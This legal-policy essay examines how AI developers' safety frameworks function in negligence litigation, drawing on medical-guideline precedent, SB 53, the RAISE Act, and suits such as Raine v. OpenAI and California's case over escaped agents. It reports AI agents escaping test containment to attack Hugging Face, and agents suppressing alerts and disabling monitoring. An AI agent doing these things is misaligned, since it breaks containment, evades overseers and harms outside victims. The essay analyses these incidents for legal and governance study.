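Suppose reasonable care requires a supermarket to check its floors every hour, and the store's manual says every 30 minutes. Staff check every 45 minutes, and a customer slips. The store has done more than the law requires, but it looks careless because the customer's lawyer can show the jury that it broke its own rule. If the store had no manual, the lawyer wouldn't have that evidence.

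In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a streetcar company's private rules were not admissible to prove negligence. It reasoned that admitting them would leave a company worse off in court the more carefully it wrote its rules. New York's highest court took a narrower position in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992). It said that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

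The Indiana Supreme Court took a middle position in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the jury had seen parts of Wal-Mart's manual on dealing with spills. The trial judge told jurors they could treat the manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may choose to do more than ordinary care requires, and that jurors must judge it by what a reasonable person would do, whatever the company believes.

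Massachusetts courts have protected companies less. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a dump truck without a working reversing alarm backed into a police officer and killed him. The company's safety policy required the alarm, though no law did. The state's highest court ruled that the jury could treat the breach of that policy as evidence of negligence, and upheld the company's conviction for vehicular homicide.

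The worry about punishing caution is reasonable, but it doesn't justify excluding the rule altogether. A written rule shows that the company knew about a danger and thought a precaution was practical, and jurors need to know both. Indiana courts let jurors hear this evidence but tell them not to treat the rule as the standard. Some jurors will probably find that distinction hard to apply.

New York's approach would be hard to apply in a new industry. A judge cannot tell whether a rule exceeds reasonable care without knowing what reasonable care is. Judges have plenty of cases about wet shop floors to guide them, but almost none about how to contain an AI model that can break into other companies' computers.

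### A survey of 107 technology cases

Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts use technical standards of every kind, from government regulations to company policies. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability". They read the results and found 107 cases in which a standard mattered to the court's decision.

Hurwitz and Lu conclude that compliance with a standard almost never settles a case and that departing from one is rarely enough to prove liability. In one Georgia case, for example, the court let jurors consider international machine-safety standards, but only as one factor among several. The Illinois Supreme Court similarly held in a 2011 case against Ford that compliance with regulations and industry standards was evidence in the company's favour but did not rule out liability.

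The exceptions mostly come from legislatures. A Michigan law protected the makers of federally approved drugs almost completely from liability, and Texas gives a car maker that meets federal safety standards a presumption in its favour, which the injured person can rebut. Federal rules sometimes override state injury law. Following voluntary standards rarely protects a company this much, though it can help the company avoid punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

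Pennsylvania is harsher on defendants. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), its highest court held that a manufacturer may not use compliance with industry standards to show that a product's design is safe. The court reasoned that the state's product liability law concerns the product, while evidence of compliance draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct. If courts classify AI models as products, a developer in Pennsylvania might not be able to tell the jury that it followed a recognised standard.

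The date of a standard also matters. A Mississippi court refused to accept that an engineering standard published in 1975 proved what the industry knew in 1974. But a federal appeals court allowed an expert to use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. AI developers change their models and safeguards every few months, so these arguments will come up often. An injured person's lawyer will argue that a safeguard added in June was feasible in March, and the developer will reply that nobody knew then that it was necessary.

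The survey does not count how many of its 107 cases came out each way, so "almost never" and "rarely" are the researchers' impressions. It covers only reported decisions, which leaves out most settlements. It also includes few cases about a company's own rules, probably because the searches it lists were for "industry standard" and the names of standards bodies.

Hurwitz also relied heavily on ChatGPT. He gave it the case summaries and his outlines, asked it to look for patterns, and had it draft the survey and the discussion of AI, which he then revised. The article discloses this and describes his checks, which included asking ChatGPT to find false citations. At least one error seems to remain. A footnote cites a Michigan case, *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, whose name appears to combine those of a Pennsylvania decision and a New York one that the article cites elsewhere.

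The main conclusion is still believable because it agrees with what courts have said since *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 tugboat case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) put slightly more weight on departures, saying in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts generally regard a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. The two accounts are compatible, since strong evidence can fall short of proof.

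Following its own safety rule should count less in a company's favour than following an industry standard, because the company could have written an easy rule. Breaking its own rule may look worse than breaking an industry standard, since the company had already decided the precaution was worth taking.

### Could AI developers get the same deference as doctors?

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, suggests that courts should judge AI developers by custom, as they judge doctors. He thinks a single standard of reasonable care would be too hard to define because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree. Under a custom rule, a developer could follow a minority approach without being negligent, but would still be liable for something no competent developer would do.

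Hurwitz and Lu found no strong equivalent of this deference in their technology cases. They think courts may be less willing to extend it to AI because AI engineers, unlike doctors, have no licensing body that can discipline them. Deferring to industry custom would also be a problem if only a handful of companies build the most capable models, because those companies could decide together what the law required of them.

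In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) want courts to apply the ordinary rule, under which following a common practice is no excuse if the practice is unreasonable. They argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. "Force" slightly overstates the influence a voluntary standard can have on a jury. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that the current standards deserve much weight, because they are too new to reflect long experience with accidents.

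### What safety frameworks contain

A typical framework lists the dangers a developer will test for, such as help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. For each danger, it describes a worrying level of capability and the safeguards the developer will put in place if a model reaches that level. It also states who in the company decides whether to release the model.

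OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), it requires special safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

A developer's safety framework can count against it in court even if the developer follows it. Negligence law covers only harm that a reasonable company could have foreseen, and a developer that has published a plan for dealing with AI cyberattacks would find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues make this point about misuse, noting that many developers openly acknowledge that it could happen.

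Some plaintiffs will go further and argue that a framework creates a duty. Och (2026), a lawyer who counsels clients through litigation, warns in *Negligence & AI* that they may recast a company's policies and public statements as a "self‑imposed duty". She advises companies to write realistic policies and carry them out rather than avoid writing them.

*Syngenta* suggests that this argument will often fail. If an AI agent attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital has probably never read the developer's framework, so it cannot claim to have relied on it. It would have to show that the developer increased the hospital's risk. Failing to take a promised precaution may not be enough, because the hospital would have been no safer if the developer had promised nothing. The hospital could still use the framework as evidence of what the developer thought was necessary.

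### What California and New York require

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes California's SB 53 as the country's first law regulating the developers of the most advanced models. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about whether they are complying. The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which Fortune describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

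New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that must publish a framework | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
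| Who may sue over a violation | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Safe harbour in injury suits | None | None |

An injured person therefore cannot sue a developer under either law for departing from its framework, but she can still sue for negligence. In *Saunders*, the company's internal standards were only evidence, while the permit condition had legal force. A framework used to be like the internal standards. Now that California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, a lawyer can argue that the framework is more like the permit condition, and that violating it is negligence per se.

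The argument has a serious weakness because negligence per se applies only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. SB 53 is about catastrophes, such as incidents with more than 50 deaths, so a court could easily decide that it was not meant to protect a chatbot user who harmed himself or a company that spent $2 million repairing its computers.

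The first public dispute about compliance with an AI developer's safety framework was over what the framework meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model that had reached the "high" cybersecurity risk level without the safeguards its framework requires. Fortune reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The accusation is not a legal ruling.

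The episode shows how hard it may be to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. Courts often interpret unclear wording in a contract against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, so a judge might accept the developer's interpretation, or might decide that a company should not benefit from its own vague drafting.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o, the model he had used, by compressing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its answer, OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that the model went through thorough mental health testing before release.

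Both sides are relying on OpenAI's own testing, much as a patient and a doctor can both rely on one guideline. The parents say the company had a proper process and cut it short, while OpenAI says it completed the process and that this is evidence of care. If the case reaches a jury, what the tests covered may matter more than how long they took. A developer could run thousands of tests with short messages from adults and learn little about what happens when a distressed teenager talks to the model every day for months.

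OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is of limited use to either side because it is meant to prevent catastrophes, while the tests that matter here are those of how the model responds to a vulnerable user. A developer can follow its framework exactly and still be negligent about a danger the framework leaves out.

No court has yet made findings on either side's claims. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, cites only the complaint in *Raine*, although it cites a judge's order in a similar case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In *Garcia*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's death. In May 2025 the judge refused to treat everything the chatbot wrote as protected speech and let the main claims continue. Hurwitz and Lu describe reports from January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle, subject to the court's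 approval. If other developers also settle, courts may take years to say what counts as adequate testing.

Other plaintiffs have made accusations like the Raines'. Seven complaints filed in one day allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving the public (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). These suits depend less on a published framework than on what employees told managers before the release.

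### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

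The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

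The suit relies on OpenAI's own rules, but in general terms. The complaint's introduction accuses the company of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" and of misleading the public about its monitoring and secure test environments. The introduction does not name the Preparedness Framework. The title page lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance (endangering the public at large). It does not list SB 53, although Bonta is the official who enforces that law.

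Bonta may have had practical reasons for claiming deception rather than a violation of SB 53. An SB 53 claim for breaking the framework would require the state to prove exactly what the framework demanded, and OpenAI has already called part of it ambiguous. With a deception claim, the state can compare everything OpenAI told the public with what it did. But the fines for deception are smaller. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation, so it would need to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

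OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to steps it has taken since July, including publishing a technical report and an independent one, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. These steps may help persuade a judge that no order is necessary, but they are weak evidence that the company was careful in July, because it took them afterwards.

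The argument that every laboratory has the same problem is also weak, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can find a whole industry careless. This kind of accident was not hard to imagine, either. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which a model writes a computer worm that escapes from a test environment and damages millions of machines. But being able to foresee an accident does not prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions against it, and the state still has to prove what the company knew and did. As of early December, the case has only just begun, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

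Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own safety work. According to Boone, Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer that searched less thoroughly for such problems, or didn't disclose them, would have given him less evidence. Ramakrishnan considers this a basic flaw in relying on lawsuits to make AI safe, because society depends on developers to discover new dangers and the threat of liability discourages them from looking.

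Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough records reduce the liability of responsible developers. They may be right when the records show that a developer followed its plan, but Ramakrishnan's worry applies when a developer suspects it did not. SB 53 addresses part of that worry by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents even when a report could help someone sue them, although it cannot make them report problems they never looked for.

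## What does the medical record predict for AI developers' safety frameworks?

If AI follows medicine, lawyers will use safety frameworks more to accuse developers than to defend them, and developers will make fewer firm promises. Several companies have already loosened their promises, though competition explains the biggest change better than fear of lawsuits. The medical record also suggests that frameworks will matter most before trial, that courts will distrust rules developers write together for use in court, and that strict promises will last only where they are inexpensive to keep, easy to check and actually kept. These last three predictions have less evidence so far.

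### How developers differ from doctors

A medical society writes guidelines for thousands of members, and firm wording helps some of them in court and hurts others. An AI developer writes its framework for itself and is the defendant if somebody sues, so it bears all the legal risk of a firm promise. It also gets less credit for keeping one, because jurors know it could have chosen an easy promise.

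In the earlier model of guideline wording, the threshold for departures was B/(A + B), where A is the legal harm from a departure under firm wording and B is the legal benefit of compliance. Using invented values, if A is 0.15, lowering B from 0.05 to 0.01 for a developer cuts the threshold from 25% to about 6%. This suggests that a developer worried about lawsuits should make a firm promise only if it is almost certain to keep it.

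A developer can be more certain than a medical society that its rules will be followed, because it can order its staff to follow them. It can also rewrite a rule shortly before breaking it. The developer also holds most of the evidence. A patient can get her medical records and show them to an expert, but someone injured by an AI system usually has to sue to find out what tests the developer ran.

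Few companies build the most capable models, and few people have sued them over safety. Medicine's three-to-one ratio comes from only 16 insurance files, but AI safety lawsuits are unlikely to reach even that number soon. Until they do, one judgment or settlement could change how every developer writes its framework.

Courts also defer less to AI developers than to doctors, so a framework that only matches industry practice carries less weight in court than a guideline that matches medical custom.

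### More accusation than defence

The three-to-one imbalance that Hyams and colleagues found in medicine should be at least as large for AI developers, because they get less credit for compliance than physicians do.

The main reason to doubt that the medical record applies to AI developers' safety frameworks is that the frameworks cover catastrophes. Medical guidelines deal with everyday care, which is what patients sue over. Many suits against AI developers resemble *Raine*, where such a framework is of little use to either side.

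The suits so far fit the prediction but do little to confirm it. California accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and in *Raine* OpenAI cites its own testing in its defence. These are only one example from each side, and neither relies on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Researchers could test the prediction by reading every suit in which a framework plays a part. Suppose they find 20 suits, and plaintiffs rely on the framework in 10 or fewer. If the true share were three-quarters, as in medicine, a count that low would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the medical ratio would almost certainly not apply. Researchers should count suits brought by states separately, because attorneys general choose cases differently from lawyers who work for a share of the award.

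### Before the trial

In medicine, guidelines affected which cases lawyers took and which they settled, as well as what happened at trial. Lawyers can use guidelines this way because they can compare them with the patient's records before suing. They can rarely compare a safety framework with the developer's records before suing, so frameworks will probably screen out fewer weak cases.

Public reports could make such comparisons easier. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that those models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It also describes how Anthropic monitors its models and where that monitoring falls short. After an accident, a lawyer could compare this description with what happened and might decline the case if the description was accurate.

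Frameworks are more likely to affect settlements. During a suit, the plaintiff's lawyer can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. A developer that broke its framework then has a strong reason to settle before the documents become public. A state that wants a court order may be harder to settle with than a family seeking damages. The parties in *Garcia*, the companion chatbot case, reportedly agreed to settle, but nothing suggests that a framework influenced them.

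A survey like the one Hyams and colleagues sent to malpractice lawyers would test this prediction. The prediction would be wrong if most lawyers said safety frameworks made no difference to which AI cases they filed or settled, while judges and juries regularly relied on the frameworks.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Nobody has shown how often medical societies softened their guidelines. The medical record is therefore weak evidence that AI developers will write softer safety frameworks, and the evidence from AI itself is better.

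The broadest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), from SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised much more by adopting commitments that other developers had already made.

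The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they depend partly on the graders' judgement, but they are still useful evidence about wording. Most of the frameworks let the company decide whether to pause development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A 2004 article in *Medical Economics* described a hypothetical in which defensive guideline writers switched to almost the same words. All twelve developers scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept.

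Elon Musk's company xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both loosened them.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside experts will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted publications |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | xAI will notify law enforcement immediately | xAI "may" notify law enforcement |
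| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | The safety argument for a model "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | A danger level for AI research set at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 pace | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Names three internal councils that oversee safety | "Appropriate governance function" |

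Google DeepMind also began to let itself justify releasing a model by arguing that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a team to look for new kinds of risk, but the version that Stelling and colleagues scored had no such commitment.

The researchers found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. They also caution that a company can simplify its public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

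### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's changes are easier to follow because the company publishes every version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a list of revisions. The first version dates from September 2023. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current in early December.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI. Anthropic loosened the details first, as the list of revisions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it dropped some exact testing rules, including a sixfold safety buffer, and allowed six months instead of three between reassessments of models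 it was still improving. The company said that exact methods became outdated and that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the dangers in question did not depend much on such theft. Anthropic began applying the standard to a model that same month.

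The biggest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest protections are in the industry-wide group, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its own targets for improving safety are public goals and "not hard commitments." Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

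Other parts became firmer. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of those reports. In July it began requiring itself to disclose where it had cut material from the public version. Outside reviewers may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information. When Stelling and colleagues scored the earlier frameworks, none of the twelve developers had promised to let outsiders publish their findings without suppression.

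Anthropic has therefore replaced some promises about results with promises about procedure and disclosure. It is as if a hospital stopped guaranteeing a surgeon within ten minutes and instead published how long each patient waited.

Anthropic paused releases despite the weaker wording. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company is also delaying the training of its latest model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had read the company's share-offering document as saying that it would slow down only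 if the whole industry did. A company with a softly worded framework can still act cautiously, and one with a strictly worded framework can fail to.

### Competition, learning, statutes or lawsuits?

Anthropic attributes the 2026 rewrite to competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their influence. The company says this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

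Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on what Anthropic had learned. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the old policy implied protecting future models from thieves backed by foreign states. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down just as much. He also thought the threat of a mandatory pause was distorting the company's judgement. Anthropic would have to stop if it declared that a model had crossed a danger line, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the model had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

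Neither Karnofsky nor the policy mentions the risk of being sued. That is weak evidence against a legal motive, since a company might not admit to one. The dates are stronger evidence, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, six months before the Raine family sued OpenAI and almost a year before California's SB 53 took effect.

A critic who commented on Karnofsky's essay says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He regards the rewrite as a broken promise, even though the text always allowed revisions. A court hearing a deception claim could consider what employees told people as well as what the company published.

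New statutes have affected how Anthropic organises its documents. The company says it will address legal requirements that go beyond its safety policy in separate documents, to keep the policy focused on the worst risks. Its website lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the policy. If California can enforce only the compliance framework, the separation may also let Anthropic keep ambitious goals in the policy without risking fines for missing them. Comparing the verbs in the two documents would show whether the company promises less in the compliance framework.

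The kind of promise a developer weakens is also some evidence of its motive. A company worried about competitors will weaken promises that slow it down, while one worried about lawsuits will weaken any promise that a plaintiff could read to a jury, even one that is easy to keep. Anthropic's retreat from an unconditional pause fits a worry about competitors, as does Google DeepMind's comparison with competitors. Notifying the police is almost no burden to xAI, so legal caution better explains that change, though xAI may have just wanted more freedom. Neither motive explains why Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils, which it may just have reorganised.

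Competition and technical learning are therefore the best explanations for the largest documented change, and liability may explain some smaller ones. Liability could matter more as lawsuits become more common. California has sued OpenAI over AI agents that escaped during testing, so the company's next framework will be a useful test. If OpenAI writes firmer rules on containing agents, the suit may have led to stricter standards, as lawsuits did in anaesthesia. If it softens those rules but leaves comparable rules unchanged, fear of liability would be the more likely cause. The broader prediction would be wrong if developers' frameworks became firmer over several years of growing litigation.

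### Rules that developers write together

AI developers could write something like the litigation rules that the appeals court distrusted in *Adams*, the cervical cancer case. For example, they could jointly publish a protocol under which nobody may blame a model for a cyberattack unless the model repeats the attack in all three controlled replays. Models do not behave identically every time. If a model that did launch the attack would repeat it in 60% of replays, it would repeat it in all three only 22% of the time (0.6 cubed), and 78% of valid claims would fail.

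Such a protocol would disadvantage plaintiffs more than the laboratories' rules did. Christina Adams's expert could look at the slides herself, but only the developer can run a replay on a model it keeps on its own computers. A court would also have even more reason to distrust the protocol, because nearly everyone who wrote it would be a potential defendant.

A judge may have nobody to ask outside the AI developers themselves. Pathology has thousands of experts outside any one laboratory, but few people outside the leading developers have worked with their most capable models. A court might rely on the industry's document because it is the only detailed one available. The court would have good reason to trust a document more if a government had helped write it and independent experts had tested it.

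No developer appears to have relied on a joint document of this kind in court yet. The closest practice is measuring risk against competitors. Meta's framework, for example, applies its threshold only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues instead that fixed limits could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Because both arguments can be true, a judge should not treat the industry's shared baseline as proof of reasonable care.

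The prediction would be wrong if courts excluded qualified experts on the basis of documents like the replay protocol. One such ruling from a trial judge would not be enough to show that, since the laboratory in *Adams* also won at first.

### Which strict promises last?

In medicine, the rules on monitoring patients during anaesthesia were cheap to follow and easy to check, and they lasted. Many hospitals stopped offering vaginal birth to women who had previously had a caesarean because the rule requiring surgeons to be available during labour was expensive to follow.

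Anthropic's policy follows the same pattern. Every version has required a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee it. The company also still promises to let staff report violations anonymously and not to use employment contracts to keep people from raising safety concerns. But it has dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, which could have cost it billions. Karnofsky, who works at the company, similarly concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

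One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal system that could get past the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026, about three months early. The goal was specific enough to check, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

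Karnofsky says the safeguards needed cooperation from many parts of the company and that Anthropic would not have made them so strong without something like the policy. His critic replies that someone could still get past any company's safeguards with about ten hours' work, which would barely slow a serious attacker. Anthropic has nevertheless kept its promise, which suggests that a demanding commitment can last once a company has built what it needs to meet it.

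The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind count against the prediction. A promise to notify the police is easy to keep, and anyone can check whether a document names its oversight councils, yet both companies weakened these commitments. Evidently, developers won't always maintain a commitment just because it is easy to keep and to check. Anaesthetists could also lower their insurance premiums by complying, whereas a developer may lose nothing by dropping an easy promise.

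Some promises also last because the organization that made them has never had to carry them out. A small hospital that delivers no babies, for example, can promise to have a surgeon at every birth. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was not one of the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such a company may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

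AI also changes faster than anaesthesia. Monitors that anaesthetists adopted in the 1980s remained useful, whereas Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer after 13 months. A rule that is sensible and easy to follow when a developer writes it can stop being either within a year.

Researchers could test the prediction by listing every commitment in the first version of each framework. Raters who had not seen the later versions would score each commitment on how much it costs to keep and how easy it is to check. The researchers would then record which commitments remained in the later versions. If developers dropped the cheap, easily checked commitments as often as the others, the prediction drawn from anaesthesia would be wrong.

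### The cost of finding a danger

A softer framework is at least visible, unlike research that a developer never does. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from doing such research and from disclosing the risks they find. In a summary on The ALI Adviser, an American Law Institute site, he calls liability "actively perverse" in its effect on disclosure.

For example, a developer might think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, it has a 5% chance of causing an accident with $1 billion in damage. The developer could run a free test that would certainly find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million.

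Testing would cost the developer an average of $6 million, which is 20% of the price of the fix. Not testing would cause an average of $10 million in damage, so society is better off with the test. But the developer pays for an accident only if a court finds it negligent. If the chance of that is 30% because nobody at the company knew about the flaw, not testing costs the developer an average of $3 million. Once the developer knows about the flaw, a court would almost certainly find it negligent for releasing the model unfixed. The developer therefore saves $3 million on average by not testing.

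Supporters of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, can use the same example. Ignorance would then cost the full $10 million, so testing would be cheaper. If the only problem were that ignorance is a good defence, strict liability would solve it by removing that defence.

Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability takes too little account of the benefits AI brings to people other than the developer and its customers. A company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back useful models. He prefers negligence, which is flexible enough to weigh harm and benefit, with an addition borrowed from product liability. If a model does something that would be a serious wrong or crime if a human did it, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect, the injured person could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness.

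In the example, that rule would help if it raised the chance of a negligence finding above 60%, because not testing would then cost more than the $6 million for testing. Courts could also treat the failure to test as careless in itself, and that would be easier to prove if the developer had promised the test in its framework.

But Ramakrishnan's most important reply to supporters of strict liability is that no change to the liability rules can fully solve the problem. Even under strict liability, the victim has to show that the model caused the harm, and the developer's own research may be the best evidence of that. The developer might run the test, fix what it can and keep the results secret. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts with the power to make developers investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is hurt.

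Kierans and colleagues support their more hopeful view of record-keeping with research on the nuclear industry that drew on judges, lawyers and insurers. But they also cite a study of Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster, which found habitual "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A company with this habit can keep excellent records that leave out the dangers it chose not to examine.

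Anthropic's published risk reports show that liability does not stop all disclosure, but they don't reveal what developers chose not to investigate. Karnofsky's account suggests that lawsuits are only part of the problem, since the pressure he felt to find a model safe came from the company's own rule that it must stop if the model was dangerous.

### What would legal protection do to the wording?

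In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a safe harbour. Governments would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteered and met a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from injury suits over customers' misuse of their models.

Kierans and colleagues favour certification by a federal body. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits damages for an American nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. They think a similar limit could persuade developers to accept strict standards. But they stress that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' own security was inadequate, and they want AI developers to stay responsible for misuse too. Ball's plan would remove much of that liability.

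Which plan is better depends on who can prevent misuse. If a criminal could easily get the same help from another company's model, making one developer pay may prevent little harm. If the developer's safeguards are the main obstacle to misuse, the developer needs a reason to maintain them, and under Ball's plan the certifier would have to provide it. The protection he proposes would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out without a customer misusing them.

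Maine's experience and the Oregon study suggest that a narrow safe harbour would have modest results. However, developers may value the protection more than doctors did, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them.

If a safe harbour also protects developers who follow frameworks they wrote themselves, a company can earn that protection by writing an easy one. An outside certifier solves this problem only if it has a reason to be strict. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, which could tempt them to win clients by setting looser requirements, and he includes safeguards against that. Making certifiers pay part of the damages would be a further safeguard, because it would give them the same reason to be strict that obstetricians' insurers had.

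Legislators could instead stop plaintiffs from using a framework against the company that wrote it, as Maine did with medical guidelines. That would remove the company's legal reason to soften its commitments, but it would also remove part of the penalty for breaking them and deprive jurors of useful evidence.

The table applies the wording model to these options, using invented values and treating each fine as a payment. A developer has more reason to soften its wording when the threshold is low.

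| Legal rule | A | B | Threshold | Effect on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework is ordinary evidence | 0.15 | 0.01 | 6% | Strong reason to soften |
| Presumption of care for following one's own framework | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% | Firm wording is safer, but so is an easy rule |
| Plaintiffs may not use the framework | 0 | 0.01 | 100% | No legal reason to soften, and less reason to comply |
| Fines for breaking one's own framework | 0.30 | 0.01 | 3% | Stronger reason to soften whatever the law leaves open |
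| Damages cap for every developer that halves payments | 0.075 | 0.005 | 6% | None |

SB 53 resembles the fourth row in letting developers decide how strict their promises are. It makes frameworks more meaningful but gives developers a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague framework makes that harder to decide.

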